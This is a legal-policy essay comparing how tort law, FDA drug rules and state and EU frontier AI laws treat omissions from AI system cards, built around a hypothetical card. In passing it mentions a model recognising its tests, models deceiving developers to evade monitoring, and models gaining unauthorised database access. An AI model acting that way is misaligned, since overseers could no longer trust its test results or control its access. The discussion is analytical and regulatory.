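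In the newest case, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a Missouri jury awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because the weedkiller Roundup carried no cancer warning. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency had registered Roundup with a label that had no cancer warning, and the majority treated that decision as a federal requirement that a jury could not alter.

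Durnell relied on a provision under which a registered pesticide can still be misbranded. The majority replied that the provision preserves the agency's power to enforce the law and doesn't apply to state tort suits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the claim could proceed because it paralleled the federal statute.

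The ruling threatens tens of thousands of Roundup cases. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products covered by similar federal clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs, so *Wyeth* and *Albrecht* should still govern prescription-drug cases.

For now, *Durnell* changes little for AI developers, since no federal agency approves the warnings in system cards. It would matter a great deal if Congress created such an agency, because a statute with a clause like the pesticide law's could let the regulator's approval of a system card block every state claim that the card should have warned of more. Without that clause, developers would probably fall under *Albrecht*, which would protect them only if they told the regulator everything. *Buckman* concerns lies to federal agencies, so it shouldn't stop a California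 court from considering what a developer hid from a state office.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

These rules apply only to products. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes things like electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In 1988 two foragers ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants, as Tone (2026) recounts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article for the free speech group FIRE. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher in 1991, reasoning that the book's contents were ideas. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

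The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, decided in May 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. The court distinguished complaints about what the characters wrote, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from complaints about the app's design. The design complaints were that the company didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters with human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design, and not from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which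 a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit someone.

The failure-to-warn claim survived too. The defendants argued that Garcia hadn't shown she monitored her son's devices or ever read software warnings. The judge found no authority requiring a parent to plead a history of heeding warnings, and accepted Garcia's claim that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers as sufficient. On foreseeability, the judge pointed to allegations that the defendants knew the risks, including concerns that Google employees had raised about an earlier chatbot. Internal safety work is useful to a claimant as evidence of what the company knew.

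The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it came at a stage when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. *The Listener's First Amendment* reads the ruling as treating the app as a product without holding that it is one, although the judge's own wording is firmer than that. She also declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech that the First Amendment protects. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeals court will review the ruling.

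Later private suits have established little law. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a case record compiled for an app company. In February a San Francisco court put twelve suits against OpenAI under common management (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The April ruling in the Soelberg case left open whether ChatGPT is a product.

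In May, Google asked a California federal court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable subject for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI in one October week, alongside eight suits by state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

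The litigation over social media addiction offers claimants some encouragement. The judge in a trial against Meta and YouTube distinguished liability for a platform's design from liability for its content, and repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities protected by Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from claims over what users post. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* presents this as a preview of the AI cases. The parallel is imperfect because a chatbot writes its own messages, and those messages usually cause the harm. This is less of a problem for a failure-to-warn claim than for most claims, since the omission at issue is the developer's own. But the claim would fail under a broad ruling that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, which AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved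 Chatbot Issues* describes as likely to defeat most tort claims.

### Europe's answer

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Information itself still isn't a product, so the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia would probably avoid product liability in Europe too.

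A product is defective under the directive if, given its instructions and warnings, it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Makers can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, but a maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

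The rules on evidence matter more for hidden test results. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A US claimant also gets internal documents, but in most cases only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

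The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital cannot. The EU abandoned a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*.

### An objective standard, applied after the injury

Failure-to-warn claims are attractive because a developer gains little from ignorance or vagueness. Deleting a specific sentence helps a company under the securities rule, but in product liability it removes a warning. A company that skips a test is still responsible for what the test would have found. The claim also belongs to the injured people, who may never have heard of the company's annual report.

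A company also cannot excuse its carelessness by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver. Other owners commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards therefore already carry legal weight, since a court can use them to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

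The drawbacks are serious. The most obvious is that a claimant needs an injury, so for catastrophic risks the law acts after the event it ought to prevent. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue before a disaster. The prospect of damages might still make a developer careful, but less so for harms larger than the company could pay for. Kierans and colleagues point to the same gap in nuclear power, where US law caps liability at the insurance available to the industry.

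Proving causation is hard even for injuries that have already happened. Many things contribute to a suicide, and OpenAI has answered the Raine family by blaming the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). A cyberattack would raise further questions, because the attackers may have used several models along with ordinary hacking tools, and the victim would have to show that a warning to somebody would have stopped them.

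Too many warnings also make each one less effective. The Restatement's commentary cautions that warnings of obvious risks make people ignore the rest, and a maker that fears lawsuits has an incentive to warn of everything. Risk factors in annual reports grew long in much the same way. This objection to requiring more warnings is weaker for AI than for medicines, at least so far. Replacing the general notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" with a warning about a specific danger would inform users better without adding a line. The objection is stronger for system cards, which few ordinary users read.

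A failure-to-warn claim is hard to use against omissions in system cards, because an omission causes an injury only if someone would have read the card and acted on it. A parent would more plausibly have acted on a notice inside the app, so in most consumer cases the card serves mainly as evidence of what the developer knew. The card can serve as a warning to business customers, who read it before deciding what the model may access.

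### The skipped tests, the test recognition and the biology result

Suppose a hospital read the card and gave the model broad access to its network, and a patient died after the model disrupted the hospital's systems. The family's claim over fact A, the two skipped cyber tests, would depend on what those tests would have found, not on what "safety testing" implies. An expert could find out by running them on a saved copy of the model. If the results show a dangerous ability, the court treats the developer as having known of it, and the developer's own plan of five tests is good evidence of what reasonable testing required. If they show nothing, the developer had no hidden danger to warn of and the claim fails, although shareholders might still sue over the same omission.

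Fact B, the signs that the model recognised its tests, supports a stronger claim here than in securities law because the family doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to deceive. A competent evaluator who saw those signs would have tested further or told customers how little the results proved. The developer can't defend itself by showing that rivals kept quiet about similar signs. The main difficulty is causation, because the family needs evidence that the hospital would have restricted the model's access if it had known about the signs. The hospital, which may be a defendant itself, has reason to provide that evidence.

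Silence about fact C, the biology result, does not protect the developer here. If the model gives laboratory staff advice that could expose them to a pathogen, the developer should have warned them, and a worker who falls ill has a good claim. The greater fear is that someone will use the model to make a weapon. Warning that person would be useless, or might even advertise what the model can do. The victims would do better to argue that the developer was careless to release the model without stronger safeguards, which is a claim about design and conduct. A government could act on the biology result before anyone was hurt, but the law on failure to warn imposes no general duty on developers to tell governments.

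## Drug regulation: the company must give the regulator the whole safety record

Drug law does require a company to tell the government what it knows about a drug's safety. A company can't sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the application must contain every study the company sponsored, including those with bad results. Doctors and patients get a much shorter document, the label. A company can lawfully leave a fact off the label and still lose the right to sell the drug because it kept that fact from the FDA.

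### What a label may not leave out

Selling a misbranded drug is a federal crime. Under the statutory section *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a drug is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular". Another section, *Definitions; generally*, requires courts deciding whether labelling or advertising is misleading to consider whether it omits material facts. These include facts that are material in light of the company's claims, and facts that are material to the consequences of using the drug as the label directs or in customary ways.

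A claim that leaves out a fact undercutting it is a half-truth, which securities law would also cover. The provision on consequences goes further, because under it a label that makes no claim about the liver can still mislead by not mentioning that the drug can damage the liver. Congress therefore made some pure omissions misleading by definition, which the FTC declined to do in the tractor case and the Supreme Court in *Macquarie*.

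Because the rule covers customary use, a company can't avoid disclosure by writing narrow directions. If doctors commonly prescribe a drug for longer than the label recommends, the company has to reveal what happens to patients who take it that long. Under the same rule, a chatbot maker couldn't justify an omission by citing terms of service that forbid medical questions if millions of people ask them anyway.

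The FDA's rule, in the 2024 Code of Federal Regulations, is blunter than the statute. It deems labelling misleading if the labelling omits either kind of fact, whatever else it contains. It also bars companies from adding a statement that opinions differ about a required warning, though a drug maker that thinks a warning is excessive can still argue with the FDA.

### The record behind the label

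The company must tell the regulator far more. The federal regulation *Content and format of an NDA* (eCFR) lists what a new drug application (NDA) must contain. The company must report every investigation it sponsored of the drug, and any other information pertinent to the FDA's evaluation, from any source, including unpublished papers. For trials it abandoned or hasn't finished, it must include the protocol (the written plan for the trial) and a brief description of the results. It must also list the countries where the drug has been withdrawn from sale over safety or effectiveness.

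The company must keep reporting while the FDA reviews its application, because it keeps learning about the drug's safety. Four months after applying, it must send a safety update, with the case report forms of every patient who died during a study or dropped out because of an adverse event. This applies even if the company has made no statement that these facts would contradict. The company has some discretion over which outside information is "pertinent", but none over its own studies.

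Under section 355 of the drug statute, the FDA must refuse an application that lacks "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. It must also refuse if the results don't show that the drug is safe, or if it has too little information to decide. Under the FDA's rules, an untrue statement of material fact is also a ground for refusal. If the FDA discovers such a statement after approval, the statute requires it to withdraw the approval after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. That provision doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone.

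Even drug law treats omissions a little more leniently than false statements. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lets the FDA begin proceedings to withdraw approval if a company left out a study it sponsored and did not explain the omission. A company that explains the omission reveals that the study exists, so the FDA can ask for it. SB 53's rule on redactions is similar, but no regulator can refuse a licence if the developer's explanation is poor.

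### From one doctor's report to a new label

Suppose a drug's label warns of hepatitis, and a doctor tells the maker that a patient taking it is in hospital with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the company to report any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. The hospital stay makes the event serious, as would a death, a lasting disability or a birth defect. The event is also unexpected because the label doesn't list necrosis, and the regulation, which uses this same liver example, counts a more severe form of a listed reaction as unexpected.

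The company must report the case even if its medical staff are convinced that the patient's drinking caused the damage, because the rule covers adverse events "whether or not considered drug related". It must then investigate and pass on anything new within another 15 days. It can state its own view of the cause, and under the rule a report is not an admission that the drug did the harm.

Less alarming events go into periodic reports, which the company files quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. A separate annual report, described in eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*, must summarise significant new information that might affect the drug's safety, effectiveness or labelling. It must also cover completed trials that the company never published.

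FDA reviewers can now compare the liver case with reports about other patients. If they decide that the label should mention necrosis, the statute lets the FDA demand a change based on "new safety information". That term covers adverse event reports, according to the copy of the definition on CustomsMobile. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If the FDA disagrees with the response, the two sides have up to 30 days to discuss it. The FDA can then issue an order within 15 days, and the company has 15 more to submit the new label.

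The process takes about 90 days in total, unless the FDA extends the talks or the company appeals, and the FDA can shorten it to protect public health. A company that defies the order may not ship the drug. The company could not decide alone that the case was unimportant, but it could have strengthened the warning itself as soon as the doctor called, a power the Supreme Court noted in *Wyeth*.

The system still has gaps. Doctors mostly report voluntarily, so many reactions never reach the company or the FDA. The company's own judgement also matters again for events in studies it runs after approval, because it has to send a 15-day alert only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. Some companies break the rules, as GlaxoSmithKline admitted doing with safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia, and many have been slow to publish trial results.

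SB 53 sets the same deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and the RAISE Act sets a shorter one, but a single unexpected hospital admission is enough to trigger a drug company's reporting deadline.

### Advertisements

The FDA has less control over advertising. By statute, it generally can't require companies to get advertisements approved in advance, so they send it a copy when each one first runs. Every advertisement must still include a true statement about side effects and effectiveness. Under the regulation, reproduced in OMB.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement may not omit material facts or lack "fair balance", for instance by describing benefits in more depth or detail than risks. A system card that spent forty pages on the model's abilities and a paragraph on its failed safety tests would probably break this rule if it were a drug advertisement.

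FDA's *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024) explains that television advertisements need only a spoken summary of the main risks if the company also gives viewers a way to obtain the full label. The FDA now calls this allowance a loophole. In September 2025, after a presidential memorandum on drug advertising, it sent manufacturers what Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* describes as a flurry of letters. The agency announced thousands of warning letters and about 100 letters ordering companies to stop. It also promised a new rule for broadcast advertisements and closer oversight of social media promotion. Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026) still described both as future work in March 2026.

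A letter from the FDA is an accusation, not a court's finding. But if the accusations are mostly right, companies had for years been running misleading advertisements that the rules already forbade. By the time it sent the letters, the FDA had started to enforce those rules without changing them.

### Executives who didn't know

Drug law can also make executives criminally liable for their companies' violations. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Rodents had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse, and food safety falls under the same statute as drug labelling. Park had delegated sanitation to subordinates, though the FDA had written to him about earlier problems. The justices held that prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent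 or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but not that he intended it or took part in it. An executive can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Park was fined $250, but the offence can carry up to a year in prison, and it becomes a felony if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding under the Park doctrine without admitting that they knew about the company's false claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had spread salmonella.

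Under the Park doctrine, an executive who never saw the bad test results can still be convicted if her job gave her the power to find out and act. In a securities suit, not having seen the results would be a good defence. A similar rule would give AI companies a reason to tell their leaders early about skipped tests. Critics object to convicting people who weren't personally dishonest, and prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly. The rule might also lead a company to avoid giving its head of safety clear authority to delay a launch, because that authority would bring legal risk.

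### Why silence is expensive

Silence is often the safest course under Rule 10b-5, but a drug applicant that avoids a subject gives the FDA a reason to reject the drug, because the FDA must refuse approval when it lacks the information to judge safety. The FDA doesn't have to prove that anyone lied or wait for an injury. The company also needs approval before it can sell the drug, so it has a strong reason to answer the FDA's questions. Neither a shareholder with a fraud claim nor an injured patient has comparable leverage.

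The reporting categories remove most of the usual excuses for not reporting. An employee with the hospital record and the current label can work out in an afternoon whether a liver case is serious and unexpected, while lawyers could argue for months about whether it would matter to a reasonable investor. The rule that a report is not an admission also matters, because fear of creating evidence for a later lawsuit is one of the main reasons companies keep quiet.

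Drug law also deals fairly well with excessive disclosure. The full record goes to reviewers whose job is to read it, and the label can stay short enough for a doctor to use. The FDA can consult panels of outside experts, and for a newly approved drug it must normally publish a summary of its review within 48 hours of approval. The summary must describe disagreements with the company and within the review team, and how the FDA resolved them. Trade secrets stay private. The public therefore gets an account of the evidence that the company didn't write, whereas AI developers write the system cards for models they want to sell.

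### What frontier AI lacks

The duty to report the whole safety record depends on an expert agency with the power to refuse a licence and on some agreement about how to test the product. Frontier AI in the United States has very little of either. No federal agency approves models, and a state office that receives a summary of a developer's risk assessment can't stop the release. Patients can't sue under the drug statute, so if the FDA were understaffed or timid, much of the duty to report would go unenforced. If lawmakers copied the duty for AI without creating such an agency, developers would submit confidential files that no regulator was equipped to act on.

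The history of drug regulation weakens the objection that AI has no agreed test methods. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that their drugs were safe. Ten years later, researchers published what historians usually regard as the first modern randomised trial of a drug. The requirement to test "by all methods reasonably applicable" let the standard rise as the methods improved. The statute also lets the FDA withdraw a drug when new methods reveal a danger that the old ones missed. AI evaluators could start with similarly poor methods. But somebody would have to decide which methods were reasonable at any given time, and developers shouldn't make that decision alone.

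The pace of AI development is harder to get around. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, and developers often replace a model sooner than that. A drug's molecule also stays the same after approval, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools a week later. Adverse events would also be harder to trace. A doctor knows which pills her patient took, but a hospital recovering from a cyberattack may never learn whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

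Parts of the system would work without a licence. Makers of many over-the-counter medicines that never went through individual approval must still report serious adverse events to the FDA. Lawmakers could give AI developers a similar duty, with defined categories of reportable incidents and a promise that a report is not an admission. The office receiving the reports would need much less expertise than a licensing agency, but it would also have less leverage, because a developer that concealed an incident would risk a penalty without risking its right to sell the model.

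### The three facts in front of a regulator

Suppose the developer of the model with the incomplete system card had to win approval on the terms that apply to drugs.

The developer has no report to hand over for fact A, because it skipped the two cyber tests. The regulator would probably find out anyway. Drug companies send the FDA their protocols before they test a drug on people, so a regulator working the same way would see five planned tests and three results. The developer would also have to disclose the dropped tests, because they would be pertinent to the regulator's evaluation. The regulator could then refuse approval until the developer ran them, even if the developer missed its launch date. If the card served as the label, its sentence about cyber capability would probably also make the product misbranded, since the skipped tests are material to that claim.

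Fact B, the signs that the model recognised its tests, affects whether the test results are meaningful, so it would have to go in the application. The FDA faced a similar problem with human participants in 2024, when it declined to approve the drug MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Its advisers had worried, among other things, that many trial participants could tell whether they had taken the drug or a placebo. An AI developer might still be right that test recognition barely changed the scores, but it would have to persuade reviewers who had the transcripts. Even if the reviewers agreed that the tests were unreliable, they might not know what better test to ask for.

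Fact C, the biology result, is the easiest case. The developer ran the test, so it would have to report the result, and omitting it without explanation would be a ground for withdrawing approval. The developer couldn't object that the danger arises only if someone misuses the model, because drug applicants must submit studies of abuse and overdose where relevant, and the rules on adverse events cover both.

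The result might not have to appear on the public label, because building a weapon is neither a use the developer recommends nor a customary one. That may be an advantage, since a public warning could help people trying to build one. A regulator could instead restrict who gets the model, much as the FDA allows some dangerous drugs onto the market only with strict limits on who may prescribe or dispense them.

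## Frontier AI laws: a ban on misleading statements, with limited duties to report

California first tried something closer to drug law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report that became the basis for SB 53. Legislators then narrowed the new bill to answer its opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception to the ban on misleading statements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law that passed requires developers to publish some information and report a few other things to the state, and it bars them from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk.

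### What counts as catastrophic

Nearly every disclosure duty in SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so the definition decides how much a developer can leave out. Besides setting the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the California Legislature limited the term to "foreseeable and material" risks of a model doing one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
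- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition's cyberattack wording may not cover an attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step as it breaks into a bank, because a person is arguably overseeing the attack. The definition also does not cover deaths like Adam Raine's, because each incident involves too few people.

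The definition also excludes investors' losses on their shares, because a separate clause provides that "loss of value of equity" is not damage to property. If an attack cost a company $200 million in repairs and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which an ability could become catastrophic, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. The statute sets no standard for any of them, but the state can penalise a developer for breaking the rules it writes for itself.

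The summary in the system card has to cover only the assessments that the developer carried out under that framework, so the developer can apparently leave out an experiment done outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's testing disclosure requirements.

A developer that redacts something must keep the unredacted version for five years, which gives the state a chance to check it later. But if the developer leaves a subject out without marking a redaction, this rule doesn't require it to keep anything.

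The duty to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services is also narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if death, injury or catastrophic harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it reviews.

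### The ban and its good-faith exception

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it should cover interviews, investor presentations and reports to the Office of Emergency Services as well as system cards.

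California doesn't have to prove scienter, reliance or loss. But the law makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and a developer must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely repeats a false safety claim without checking it acts in good faith but probably not reasonably, so the exception wouldn't protect the company. That kind of carelessness is usually not enough for securities fraud. Because the legislature wrote this as an exception, the developer would probably have to prove that it applies.

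Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less is also subject to the ban, but SB 53 sets no penalty for violating it. The Attorney General might still use the Unfair Competition Law, under which breaking another statute can be an unlawful business practice, since SB 53 leaves other remedies in place.

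### Does "misleading" include half-truths?

Rule 10b-5 expressly covers statements that mislead because they omit a fact. SB 53 has no such wording, and a developer accused of telling a half-truth would emphasize that difference in its defense.

A developer could point out that legislators usually mention omissions when they want to cover them. California's own securities statute copies the wording of Rule 10b-5. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, not the one Governor Pritzker signed, would make it a violation to mislead the Attorney General "or to omit a material fact" in a particular certificate. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act barred knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions", according to the National Law Review, and the final version dropped the word "omissions". The developer would add that California cut a lot from SB 53, that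 a court shouldn't use the word "misleading" to put it back, and that courts often read penalty statutes narrowly.

The better reading is that SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers omissions that make a true statement misleading. "Misleading" has to cover something that "false" doesn't, and a true statement that misleads nearly always does so because it leaves out a fact. Rule 10b-5 needs its clause about omissions because the rest of the sentence covers only "untrue" statements. SB 53 bans misleading statements directly, so such a clause would add little. California courts have long applied the state's advertising law, which also bans misleading statements, to claims that are true but likely to deceive. The legislature also told courts to construe SB 53 liberally, which weakens the case for a narrow reading.

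New York's deletion is weaker evidence than it seems. The older wording could have covered a document that was silent on a whole subject, so removing it may have permitted pure omissions without changing the rule on half-truths. The change also came months after California passed SB 53, so it is not evidence of what California's legislators meant.

The law's purpose also supports reading the ban to cover half-truths. The committee's analysis repeats a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about lung cancer. It also warns that system cards of uneven depth can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. A ban that allowed half-truths would do little about either problem. But the tobacco companies also kept quiet, and California dealt with silence separately, by listing what developers must disclose.

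A court will therefore very probably apply the ban to half-truths but not to pure omissions. This limit matters less than it did in *Macquarie*, where Moab had to show that a missing disclosure made a statement misleading because investors couldn't sue under Rule 10b-5 for the missing disclosure itself. California's Attorney General doesn't have to show this, because failing to publish a compliant document is a separate violation with the same maximum penalty.

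### New York, Illinois, Connecticut and the European Union

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. The laws still differ, mostly in how officials find out what a company has left out.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's law and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ban and its good-faith exception. A developer's framework in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles"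 each subject, while California's must only describe how it "approaches" them. The 72 hours for reporting an incident also start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding.

Pao and colleagues write that New York explicitly prohibits false or misleading reports to the state. The final text has no separate rule for safety reports, but its general ban on misleading statements isn't limited to public ones, so it should cover these reports. A narrower provision penalises false information in the statement of ownership and contact details that large developers must file. Under the matching New York State Assembly bill, *A. 9449*, the penalty is $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct it. New York's new AI office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could close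 some gaps without another statute.

Illinois modelled its law on the other two and made one important addition, an annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. New York and Illinois both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and neither law creates a private right to sue.

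Connecticut's SB 5 requires a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports, much like an existing California rule. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. Both rules make it harder for a chief executive to claim she was unaware of employees' reports.

The EU AI Act gives outsiders the strongest tool against omissions. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission on request. For the most capable models, this documentation must include testing methods and results. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently answers a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. "Incomplete" covers an omission even if every sentence in the answer is accurate. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide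 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the rule applies only to answers, so the Commission has to know what to ask for. Developers must report serious incidents unprompted, but not every worrying test result.

| Law | When it applies | Rules that bear most on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Ban on materially false or misleading statements; incident reports within 15 days |
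| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same ban; a more detailed framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Enacted by June 2026 | Quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports for officers and directors |
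| European Union, AI Act | Duties on model developers since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to the Commission |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that countries and US states still disagree on definitions and scope. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used a tenth of the computing power that brings a model under California's law, SB 53. Congress could also override state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. For incident reporting, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but SB 53 has no similar provision for its ban on misleading statements.

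### The case for stopping halfway

Unlike the securities rule, SB 53 doesn't reward a large developer for publishing nothing. The Attorney General can act before anyone is hurt and without a fall in the share price. California also avoided building an AI version of the FDA, which would need testing standards that nobody has agreed on.

The good-faith exception has a sound purpose, even though it began as a concession to opponents. Evaluators often can't be sure what a test shows. If the state penalised every assessment that later proved wrong, a sensible company would publish as little as the law allowed. Under the exception, a developer that reports its honest reading of the evidence, and has a reasonable basis for it, faces little risk of a penalty.

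*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, gives the fullest defence of this approach. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that acting early could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They expect stronger measures to follow once disclosure has produced better evidence. One of them has since joined the California office that receives incident reports and another now works at Anthropic, so the group knows the subject well but isn't wholly independent. Their argument depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them, and they concede that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

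### Where it is weak

An Attorney General reading a card usually can't tell that tests are missing from it. California's legislators dropped the audits that might have revealed such omissions, so the state has to rely on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation. It doesn't give contractors this protection, because the legislature removed them from the bill. Illinois's audits should help from 2028, provided that auditors see the raw test records and not only the summaries.

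The duties also depend heavily on what a developer chooses to promise. A developer whose framework commits it to five named tests can be penalized for skipping two, while one that promises only "appropriate testing" risks very little. Securities law creates the same incentive to be vague, but here it affects the framework, which defines the developer's other duties. Singer and colleagues treat how detailed frameworks should be as an open choice for California, and it may be the most important one the state makes.

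Incident reporting misses many events that a regulator would want to know about. *Trust but Verify* gives two examples of risks that have become real: models that exploited previously unknown software flaws, and models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Neither would count as a critical safety incident in California unless it caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or the model had deceived its developer in the way the statute describes. Singer and colleagues say California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

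SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for large developers. It is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in revenue, which could be fined up to $300 million under EU law. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a misleading sentence that appears in a model card, a blog post and three interviews is one violation or five. A finding of deception could also hurt a developer's reputation and help other claimants, which may deter it more than the penalty does.

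### Judging the three facts

Suppose a large developer published the system card in California.

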